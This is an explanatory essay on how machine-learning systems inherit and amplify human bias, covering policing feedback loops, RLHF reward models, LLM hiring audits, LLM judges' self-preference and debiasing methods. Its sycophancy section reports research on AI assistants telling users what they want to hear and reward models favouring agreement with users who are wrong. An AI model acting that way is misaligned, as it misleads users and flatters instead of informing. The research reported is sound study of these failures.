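Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed the loop with a standard urn model from probability theory. In their model, a city has one officer and two areas, A and B. The urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

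If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts, so the final share doesn't show that the rates are equal. With 600 red balls and 400 black ones at the start, it will almost certainly settle near 60%, so an old imbalance in patrols lasts indefinitely but doesn't grow on average. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely, and a few early random draws can determine where the patrols go.

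If the rates differ at all, one area eventually gets all the patrols. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of new balls are black. When 60% are black, 62.3% of new balls are. Black balls always make up a larger share of the new balls than of the urn, so their share of the urn keeps rising towards 100%, although B has only 52.4% of the crime.

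With rates this close, the drift is extremely slow. If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour, it would typically hold about 300,000 before two thirds were black. B eventually dominates even if the old records favoured A. In the long run, this urn exaggerates a real difference between the areas, and an old prejudice lasts indefinitely only if the areas are equal.

The drift is faster if old records drop out, because new ones then make up a larger share of the urn. Ensign and colleagues simulated this for the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug crime, giving each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round. A fair division would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days that area came to receive nearly all of them.

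Residents also report crimes themselves, and if these reports don't depend on patrols, they hold the loop back. For the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the urn's equations give these results:

| What goes into the urn | B's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| Only crimes that officers find | 100% |
| Officers' finds and residents' reports, weighted equally | 53.6% |
| Only residents' reports | 52.4% |
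| Officers' finds, after discarding more of them where patrols are frequent | 52.4% |

In the last row, if 90% of patrols go to one area, the police discard 90% of the crimes that officers find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. This offsets the extra patrols, so the records come to reflect the true crime rates. Both this correction and the benefit from residents' reports depend on the assumption that the crimes officers find and residents report follow the true rates, but Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

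### Fresh labels and second chances

The same kind of loop can arise with ratings if a model's output becomes part of its next set of labels. Taori and Hashimoto calculated how large the effect can get. Suppose readers take 1 point off a group's ratings, and each new model takes off 0.2 points more than its training labels did. If readers supply half of the new labels and the model supplies the other half, the penalty in the labels settles at 1.2 points and the model's own penalty at 1.4. If readers supply only a fifth, the figures are 1.8 and 2.0. If they supply none, the penalty grows without limit.

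In general, the bias can grow by at most

δ × (m + k) / m

where δ is the most that a model adds to the bias in its labels, and each round brings m new examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model. A model that copies its labels exactly has a δ of zero, so retraining it any number of times leaves the preference where it was.

Taori and Hashimoto's experiments broadly fit this result. In one, they used types of photograph that were labelled female about 70% of the time. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time, and this rose to 97% after 16 rounds in which models supplied 80% of the new labels. In another, half the pictures showed dogs, and the first model answered "dog" about half the time. That share rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, again with models supplying 80% of the new labels. The classifier's accuracy improved over the same period because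 the data set was growing, so a developer watching only accuracy might not notice the rising bias.

When a model is trained on outcomes rather than ratings, it can correct an estimate that is too low, but only if the organisation sees outcomes for people the model would reject. Suppose 60% of a certain college's graduates normally succeed at a firm, but only 40 of the first 100 it hired did, mostly because of bad luck. If the firm hires only people with at least a 50% predicted chance of success, it hires no more from that college and the estimate stays at 40%. If it hires 20 a year anyway, about 12 of them succeed each year, and after five years the estimate reaches 100 out of 200, or 50%. An estimate that is too high gets corrected without special effort, because the firm keeps hiring the college's graduates and sees more of them fail than predicted.

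Random patrols have the same effect in the urn model. Ensign and colleagues note that if two areas had equal crime rates, an officer who visited them at random would learn that the rates were equal. This evidence comes from mathematics and simulations. In the hiring example, the remedy would fail if the outcome were measured by reviews from managers who dislike the college.

### When people learn from the model

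Taori and Hashimoto's limit assumes that the people who supply fresh labels keep judging as they did before. Glickman and Sharot found that working with a biased model can change people's own judgments. They paired 50 new participants with the network that answered "more sad" 65% of the time. Working alone, the participants had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 sets of faces, they then gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own.

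Participants switched their answer in about a third of the cases where the network's answer differed from theirs. Their initial answers also shifted, even though they gave these before seeing its answer for that set. They answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time overall and 61.4% in the last of six blocks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. These people had studied the first group's answers and said "more sad" 54.8% of the time. Participants who saw their answers did not shift measurably (51.5%, against 50.6% when working alone). Participants who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person said "more sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block. Those who saw people's answers presented as an AI's reached 54.6%. So both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI seem to have contributed to the shift.

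In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. By the researchers' measures, the two algorithms influenced people to the same degree, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

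Most of these tasks were quick perceptual judgments, and the researchers don't know how long the effects last. They showed both halves of the loop, but they did not train a new model on the shifted answers to run it a second time.

Related experiments have found similar effects with social stereotypes. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 participants chose character traits that fitted photographs of strangers. Gender-stereotyped advice that participants believed came from an AI made their choices more stereotyped than before. Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias but had a weaker influence.

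In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview, for 16 occupations ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The study mainly compared how often people chose equally qualified white and non-white men. With no AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose both groups at equal rates. When simulated AI advice favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time, whether or not the advice matched common stereotypes.

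Because the résumés were equally good, participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate, and they had little other basis for a decision. Recruiters might resist more when a biased recommendation means rejecting a clearly better candidate. Wilson and colleagues also say that earlier findings are inconsistent on whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias. At Jobindex, for example, recruiters who checked the AI list contacted women at rates closer to men's than the list alone would have produced.

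Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, had people classify fictitious tissue samples, first with help from a system that made systematic errors and then without help. Warning them that AI can be wrong or biased made them less likely to adopt the system's errors, but those who had its help still made more mistakes than people who worked alone throughout. In an earlier study by the same researchers, people kept making a biased system's errors after its help ended. An organisation that wants fresh labels may therefore need raters who have never worked with the model, since hiding its scores from its regular users might not be enough.

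## Do language models trained on human ratings do the same?

Franglen's program copied the preferences of the selectors at the school that used it. Chat models such as ChatGPT also learn from raters, but these are people recruited by the developer, or users of a public website, who compare answers to all sorts of requests. An employer who later uses the model to screen applicants usually doesn't know these raters. The model may therefore reproduce their preferences rather than the employer's.

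### From choices between answers to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly.

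The label here is the annotator's choice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the formula that most reward models use, named after Bradley and Terry. For answers A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. As with accept/reject decisions, training uses log loss, so the fitted probability approaches the share of annotators who chose A.

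Suppose annotators respond to an answer's quality, q, but also give a bonus, b, to long answers. Let L be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. If the annotators' choices follow

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q(A) − q(B) + b[L(A) − L(B)])

then the reward that fits them is r = q + bL, plus a constant that cancels out. The bonus enters the reward in the same way that the selectors' penalty entered the admission score. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, b is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The calculation is the same for a liking for confident answers, or for answers that agree with the user. Asking for comparisons may encourage such likings, since *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that they tend to favour assertive or rhetorically striking answers.

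Tuning can then exaggerate the bonus. Developers usually penalise the chat model for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, tuning multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β measures how strongly training favours a higher reward r, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If half the original answers were long, and long and short answers are equally good, 60% will be long at β = 1 and 88% at β = 5. Some systems instead draw several answers and return the one with the highest reward. With four draws, at least one answer is long 94% of the time, and the system then returns a long one, however small the bonus.

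### Do annotators reward flattery?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by confirming a mistaken belief. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found it in five AI assistants. They also examined people's choices between pairs of answers. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The annotators' preferences therefore seemed a likely cause of the sycophancy.

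Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference would make a model more sycophantic. For a request that contains a false belief, they compared the average reward of answers that agree with the belief to that of answers that correct it. If agreement has the higher average, light tuning makes the model agree more often. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits the annotators exactly, this happens whenever the average log-odds of their choosing agreement over correction is above zero.

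That condition is different from a majority preference. Suppose annotators compare ten pairs of answers and choose the agreeing one 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine pairs and −3.89 for the other, so the average is about −0.21. Light tuning would therefore make agreement rarer, even though annotators favor it in nine of the ten pairs.

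Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to a correct answer, then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with the models. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the rest. The experiment supports the second half of the argument, that rewards favouring agreement lead to more agreement in behaviour. It doesn't show that the annotators behind these reward models had favoured agreement, because the researchers measured the rewards and not the annotators' original choices.

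In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human choices themselves in three public collections of comparisons: HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer; Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote; and Community Alignment, where the annotators came from five countries. A language model rated how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. Its ratings matched people's judgments on about 92% of test items.

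The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Ties were the most common result in all three collections, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery and models learn to flatter from them.

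Tuning can enlarge a small lean, so even these small totals could matter. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two collections, close to the 60% in the example above. But the more agreeable answer may also have been better in other ways, which these totals don't account for. The clearest sign of a harmful preference is the 23.4% in Chatbot Arena, which has no counterpart in Community Alignment.

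The choice of raters therefore matters, as it did in admissions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) also found that annotators in other collections preferred politer answers, while voters in the arena data did not appear to. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the request also judges the answers, since people tend to favour answers that match their own mistakes. The Chatbot Arena figure fits this conjecture, but the three collections differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

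Sycophancy also has sources other than annotators. Developers increasingly have a language model judge responses against written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against criteria that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than when the criteria played those values down. They had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. The annotators' choices were the same in both conditions, although earlier training may have made the models responsive to such profiles.

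### Preferences that were there before the ratings

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it has tendencies before it is trained on any human comparisons. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

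The pattern held across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question. Those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher, and those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher. The same difference appeared in the word probabilities of the original pretrained models.

They then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest early in training and narrowed with more comparisons. Narrowing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

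When there is little training data, ridge regression keeps its weights near zero, while a reward model stays near its starting point, which already favours some answers over others. This bias presumably comes from text written by people who were not rating anything.

Reward models can also differ from people on the features they supposedly learned from annotators to prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with human choices when one answer was longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon. The study's measure of mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, but only about 15% for structured formatting. The preference for structure therefore looks mostly like one the models copied from people. Their preference for jargon was much stronger than people's. It could have started as a weaker human preference, or the models may have learned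 to associate jargon with something else that annotators valued.

### Language models as judges of applicants

When an employer asks a general chat model to screen applications, the model has not been trained on that employer's past ratings, so it has not learned the employer's habits. It may still reflect attitudes from its pretraining text, its annotators or its developer's rules, and these may differ from the employer's.

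In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran correspondence tests on 14 models using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. They gave each model one fictitious candidate at a time and recorded a yes or no to a telephone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, selected candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. The racial gap is similar to the 1.6 points that the large field experiment found among human employers at 108 American firms.

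None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Of the 12 later models tested for sex, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap. If these models were just repeating employers' past decisions, the gaps should have kept their old direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' tuning reversed them. That is plausible but untested. The evidence for a change over time also rests on a single model from 2023.

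Other audits have found different patterns. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, cites an experiment by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred female candidates across 70 professions. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes a large experiment by An and colleagues in which several models gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. An average for all men or all Black applicants could hide this pattern.

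In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found an advantage for men. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Besides the name, title and pronouns, the versions differed in stereotyped wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers tested the two kinds of signal separately in four models. The stereotyped words raised men's estimates in all eight combinations, while the name, title and pronouns did so in four.

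The conflict with Gao and colleagues may arise partly because the models were asked different questions. A model asked whom to interview has to make a recommendation, whereas a model asked for a salary may be describing what men and women actually earn. Such an estimate could accurately reflect an unequal labour market and still harm a woman if an employer used it to set her pay.

Model ratings can also favour certain ways of speaking. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Nagarajan Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had two models score anonymised interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in Britain and Ireland and 100 in India. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including suitability for hiring, and a gap remained after the researchers controlled for vocabulary, sentence length and readability. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or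 region had no significant effect, so a test that only swapped names would have missed the gap.

The gap between countries is weaker evidence of bias than a gap between two versions of the same file, because some participants may have given better interviews. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while the others all spoke English as their first language and half of them were 30 or older.

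A model can also pass a fairness test because it evaluates applicants poorly. For example, a system that gives every applicant a 7 will show no gap between men and women. Webster audited eight AI platforms and found that several of those that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Some stereotypes may also have no human source. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports that language models developed new stereotypes in a hiring simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago.

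### Résumés that the judge wrote

Many job applicants now use language models to write documents that other language models read. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. They then gave each model only its own version and the original summary, and asked it to choose between them.

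After the researchers controlled for writing quality, the major models' preference for their own text ranged from 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so 82% means the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own summaries.

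Much of models' preference for their own text may be a preference for machine-written text in general. When the alternative came from another model, the results varied widely. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of one Llama model, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference for its own.

The effect also shrinks when the judge has more to read. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested cover letters by 11 models with nine models as judges. When the judges also saw the applicant's CV, the strongest self-preference was 0.22 points on a ten-point scale, and one model had almost none. Even so, in the worst pairing, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places because of their choice of writing tool. The researchers traced most of the pattern to features of style that the judges tended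 to agree on rewarding or penalising, such as readability and closeness to the wording of the advertisement.

Whether models favour their own work because it is their own remains disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. A fair test compares how often it does this with how often it chooses an equally bad answer from a similar model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), self-preference was no longer significant after controls for quality and each judge's strictness, but telling a judge that a text was its own did change the score. By contrast, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference was stronger for texts the judge recognised as its own, and that familiar wording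 did not fully explain it.

No past recruiter could have taught a model to prefer its own summaries, so this preference was not inherited in the same sense as the one at St George's. Annotators may have contributed indirectly, though none of these studies tested this. If they rewarded a certain polished style, tuning would teach a model to write that way, and the same model might then rate résumés in that style highly.

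### Judging from impressions and judging from evidence

Human raters are often lenient, and Rilke and Sliwka examined whether language models are too in *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026). According to *AI as the evaluator* (2026), a summary by the paper's publisher, the research network IZA@LISER, they asked a model to rate the chief executives of large American companies. They told it to put 20% of the executives in each of five categories, but it almost never used the lowest one. Its ratings were more spread out when it judged three or five people together, but still lenient. The pattern was much the same when it rated job applications of deliberately varied quality.

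IZA@LISER attributes the model's avoidance of the bottom category to its training text, which was mostly positive or neutral. If so, the model learned this human habit without training on any company's performance reviews. Unlike a uniform overestimate, the habit can change a ranking, because the model no longer separates weak candidates from average ones.

The result changed when the model had evidence to work with. In another experiment, human raters had judged workers from objective but noisy signals of their performance, and Rilke and Sliwka gave the model the same information. Its ratings were substantially more accurate than the human ones and showed no leniency. It came close to using the signals optimally, weighing each by its reliability, as in Phelps's formula. The human raters made more mistakes in weighing the signals, and their concern for the workers also affected their ratings.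 The model's ratings were the same whether or not they determined a worker's bonus.

This is good evidence that a language model need not reproduce the faults of human raters, even though it learned from human writing. The experiment gave the model a clear task and signals that supervisors' opinions had not distorted, and it did not test for preferences between groups. An employer who instead supplied managers' written comments would give the model evidence that already contained the managers' preferences.

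## What reduces an inherited preference, and why is hiding sex or race not enough?

An employer whose only records are its managers' ratings can try to keep the managers' preferences out of a model. Most people would start by deleting signs of sex or race, much as Amazon did when it edited its recruiting models to ignore the word "women's". Developers can also adjust the features or the scores, use only features that matter for the job, correct the labels, or collect new evidence, but all these methods depend on some fact that the ratings don't contain.

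### Deleting the signs of sex

Isley and colleagues tried removing signs of sex from their admissions files. They used language models to replace "he" and "she" with "they" and each name with "FIRSTNAME LASTNAME", and to neutralise titles, family terms and gendered job names. They then trained models to predict each applicant's sex from embeddings of the edited text. The AUC fell from 99.6% to 81.3%, which means that, given a random man and a random woman, a model could still identify which was which about four times in five.

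The remaining clues are proxy features. Some are easy to guess, such as an interest in ballet or a job in nursing, but others are not. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), a study of German résumés written by language models, found that sex remained easy to recover after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. Ethnicity was much harder to recover. The words that best predicted sex included "Fachkraft", a neutral term for a skilled worker, and "Sport", which few developers would think to delete. Real applicants may choose their words differently from language models.

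As a rough calculation, suppose half the applicants are women, and the strength of the clues to sex in men's and women's files follows two bell curves of equal width. With the AUC of 81.3% after deletion, an ideal model would give men an average probability of about 0.65 of being male, and women about 0.35. If raters favour men by five points, as in the most biased version of the admissions experiment, their preference adds about 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points to the gap between men's and women's average scores. With the original files, it adds about 4.6 points. Deletion therefore removes roughly two thirds of the raters' effect in this example.

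A correspondence test would miss the remaining gap because the two versions it compares are now identical. To find the gap, a developer has to check how well the neutral files predict sex, which requires a record of each applicant's sex. An organisation that avoids collecting this information, perhaps to be fair, can't run the check.

### Removing everything related to the group

Orthogonalisation goes further than deletion by changing the remaining features so that they contain no information about the group. A simple version subtracts each group's average from every feature. Suppose women average 14 on an admissions test and men average 12. A woman's score of 15 becomes +1 and a man's score of 13.5 becomes +1.5, so the model now ranks him above her. If the test measures quality accurately, she has lost her place to a weaker applicant, but if the test favours women by two points, the new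 order is correct.

When the features are completely independent of sex, any selection rule that uses only those features selects men and women, on average, in the proportions in which they applied. This penalises whichever group has the stronger applicants. Isley and colleagues also warn that it might count as illegal balancing by sex or race in the United States, though the law is unsettled.

In one experiment, researchers made each feature uncorrelated with sex, a method called orthogonalisation. The resulting models selected applicants with lower original scores than those selected by models based on the admissions officers' criteria, and still showed moderate bias in correspondence tests. Orthogonalisation is safe only if the groups are equally good on average, and their average ratings can't establish that.

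### Averaging two versions of each file

Marginalisation leaves the features alone and adjusts the score. The developer scores a male and a female version of each file and takes a weighted average:

final score = w × score of male version + (1 − w) × score of female version

If the two versions score 14 and 13 and w is 0.5, the applicant gets 13.5 whatever their sex.

Including sex as a feature during training and averaging it out afterwards can produce a fairer ranking than hiding it from the model. Suppose raters take 2 points off every woman and have nothing against nurses, but 80% of the nurses who apply are women, compared with 40% of other applicants. A model trained without sex as a feature learns to take off 1.6 points for nurses and 0.8 for everyone else, so even male nurses lose points. A model trained with it can attribute the whole penalty to sex and none to nursing. Averaging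 each applicant's predicted scores as a man and as a woman then takes 1 point off everyone, which doesn't affect the ranking. However, laws that restrict the use of sex in decisions may make this method hard to use.

Averaging introduces errors when the gap between the two versions comes from missing information. In the earlier public service example, the model gave women 1.2 points and men 0.4, which were the correct averages. Averaging them would give everyone 0.8, which is 0.4 too low for the average woman and 0.4 too high for the average man.

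Something similar seems to have happened when Isley and colleagues used marginalisation to remove the embedding model's advantage for the female versions. The resulting models generally did better than models adjusted in other ways, but they selected substantially fewer women, and a much less academically prepared class, than the models based on the officers' criteria. A developer therefore needs to know why the two versions score differently before removing the difference, and can't learn this from the scores alone.

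### Using fewer features

Another approach is to leave some features out of the model, since an extra feature can worsen predictions of true quality when the labels are biased. For models that are linear in the extra feature, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend dropping it if, among cases that are otherwise alike, its correlations with the label and with true quality have opposite signs. The developer can calculate the correlation with the label from the records, but not the correlation with true quality.

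Their study of criminal records shows how much depends on that unknown correlation. They trained two models to predict rearrest among 25,918 people arrested for serious crimes in one American county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had actually reoffended, so the researchers kept the arrest records the same and simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with location did better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

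For health care, the researchers used a synthetic version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study to train two models to predict medical costs. The larger model had 150 features, including past costs and demographics, while the smaller one had only the 128 that described current health. As a measure of true need, they counted how many of the patients each model ranked highest had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model identified more of these patients, and enrolled more Black patients, at every programme size they tried. Both models were trained on the same biased label, so leaving out features was enough to produce the improvement.

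Isley and colleagues based their features on what the admissions officers looked for. They started from the officers' scoring guide, watched them work, and revised the list when a preliminary model's scores differed sharply from the officers' judgments. This produced the 396 criteria: 335 from transcripts, 39 from letters of recommendation, 14 from essays and 8 from résumés. They used a language model to fill in the values from each document.

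The criteria predicted sex with an AUC of only 61.7%. By the same rough calculation as before, a five-point preference for men would add about 0.2 points to the gap between men's and women's average scores. In correspondence tests, models based on the criteria showed almost no bias, however large the injected preference. These models selected the groups with the highest original scores and the most even balance of men and women of all the methods the researchers compared. They also did well, but were not always the best, at selecting applicants with high past grades and entrance exam scores.

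The researchers also tried random subsets of the features in these models. Bias stayed close to zero even with a tenth of the features, but the selected applicants' original scores rose as they added more. Leaving out signs of sex was enough to pass the correspondence test, but selecting good applicants required a fairly complete set of relevant features.

The criteria offered less protection when the raters' preference concerned one of the criteria. When the researchers injected the preference for business, economics and engineering majors, the models based on the criteria still selected more women than the embedding models did. But because the criteria recorded those majors directly, the people these models selected eventually had lower original scores than the people the embedding models selected.

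The same could happen with any legitimate qualification that is more common in one group. If women more often have public service experience, raters who mark women down will make that experience look less valuable than it is. A model trained on their ratings will then give it too little weight.

The criteria can also contain other people's preferences. If referees praise men more warmly than equally good women, men will score higher on the criterion for the strength of a recommendation. The language model that fills in the values may add further preferences. When Isley and colleagues swapped the signs of sex, most of the model's values barely changed, but a few shifted detectably. The researchers didn't repeat the test with another language model.

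This method therefore requires people who can say which facts should matter, even if their overall ratings are biased. Past ratings can't replace them, because those ratings show only which facts influenced the raters. At St George's, these included the applicant's name and sex.

### Better labels

It would be better to replace the rating with a more accurate measure of quality, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they used chronic conditions instead of medical costs. If this is too expensive for every case, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a smaller group and using them to decide which features to keep.

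Reassessing a small group of people can also reveal the size of a preference. Suppose a panel that doesn't share the managers' preference carefully reassesses 200 men and 200 women. If the difference between the managers' ratings and the panel's has a standard deviation of 2 points within each sex, the estimate of the managers' preference has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A preference of one point would be easy to detect, and the firm could remove it from the old ratings before training. This works only if the panel is free of the preference and the managers treated all women alike. If they marked down only women who applied to be surgeons, adding points for every woman would raise the ratings of many who had not been marked down.

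### Reweighting the old labels

Some methods try to correct the labels without any new ones, by making assumptions about how the raters went wrong. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, keep the old labels but give some of them more weight in training. They make two assumptions:

- The true labels satisfy a fairness rule that the developer chooses, for example that equal shares of men and women are qualified.
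- The raters tried to be accurate, so their labels are as close to the true ones as possible, given the amount of bias they contain.

Jiang and Nachum measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so for equal shares, the bias multiplies the odds of a "yes" by the same factor for every member of a group. Suppose half of the female applicants of a certain kind deserve a place, so their odds are 1 to 1, and biased raters halve those odds to 1 to 2. Of 300 such women, the raters accept 100 and reject 200. If each acceptance is weighted by 2/3 in training and each rejection by 1/3, both total about 67, and the model learns the correct probability of one half.

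In practice the developer doesn't know the factor, so the algorithm starts with equal weights, trains a model, measures how far the model's decisions are from the fairness rule, then adjusts the weights and trains again. Jiang and Nachum think this carries less legal risk than training on altered records, because the algorithm never changes a label.

The researchers tested reweighting on pictures of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training pictures to "2". A model trained on these labels recognised 88.18% of the test pictures correctly. Reweighting raised this to 96.16%, close to the 97.85% that a model achieved with the true labels. However, the researchers had specified that 10% of the digits should be twos. An employer would similarly need to know what share of women are really qualified compared with men.

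Their tests on real data show why this is hard to check. On census records, reweighting reduced the gap between groups' rates of predicted high income from 0.117 to 0.004 on their measure, but raised the error rate from 14.15% to 16.51%. For past ratings, an increase like this could mean that the model had become worse, or that it had stopped copying the raters' mistakes. If the groups really differed and the raters had been fair, reweighting would introduce a bias.

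### Choosing the right fairness rule

A developer can also make the model satisfy a fairness rule during training, but some rules prevent the model from giving the right answer. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified, and the features show which people are qualified. A panel accepts all the qualified men but rejects 30 of the qualified women at random. A model that predicts the panel's most common decision for each group of similar applicants will reject all 50 qualified women, because the panel rejected most of them.

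One rule, called equal opportunity, requires the model to accept the same share of men and women among the people labelled "yes". The model can satisfy it by accepting all the qualified people of both sexes, which produces 30 apparent errors. Accepting nobody also satisfies the rule but produces 70. Choosing the option with fewer apparent errors therefore gives the correct model. A stricter rule, equalised odds, also requires equal acceptance rates among people labelled "no". The correct model accepts 30 of the 80 women with that label and none of the 50 men, so it breaks this rule.

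*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves a general version of this result. When raters wrongly reject qualified members of one group in this way, equal opportunity and reweighting can each recover the best model under certain conditions, but equalised odds and equal selection rates are inadequate. The result depends on the rejections being random. If the features reveal which qualified women the panel turned away, a model can satisfy equal opportunity by copying the panel exactly.

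Other kinds of error call for a different correction. Wang and colleagues describe a case where one group's labels are all correct, but 70% of the unqualified people in the other group are wrongly labeled positive. If the model must satisfy equal opportunity on these labels, it rejects half of the qualified people in the correctly labeled group. A model without this rule could classify that group perfectly. In another example, a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. The model appears to accept half of the qualified people in each group, but it actually accepts two thirds in one group and half in the other.

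A developer who knows how often each kind of error occurs can reverse the earlier formula for a group's average label, p. If a is again the fraction of qualified people wrongly rejected and b the fraction of unqualified people wrongly accepted, the true share of qualified people is

q = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

If a is 0.6, b is zero, and 20% of women have a "yes" label, then the true share is 0.2/0.4, or 50%. If the developer wrongly believes that a is 0.2, the formula gives 25%. Wang and colleagues build such corrections into the loss and the fairness rule. One of their methods requires the error rates in advance and another relaxes this requirement, but both assume that errors depend only on a person's group and true class. This assumption fails if raters are harsher on women in one specialty than in others.

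### Trying people the model is unsure about

A firm can also create evidence that its files lack by interviewing applicants it would normally reject. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, designed a screening model that does this deliberately. It scores each applicant as

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus

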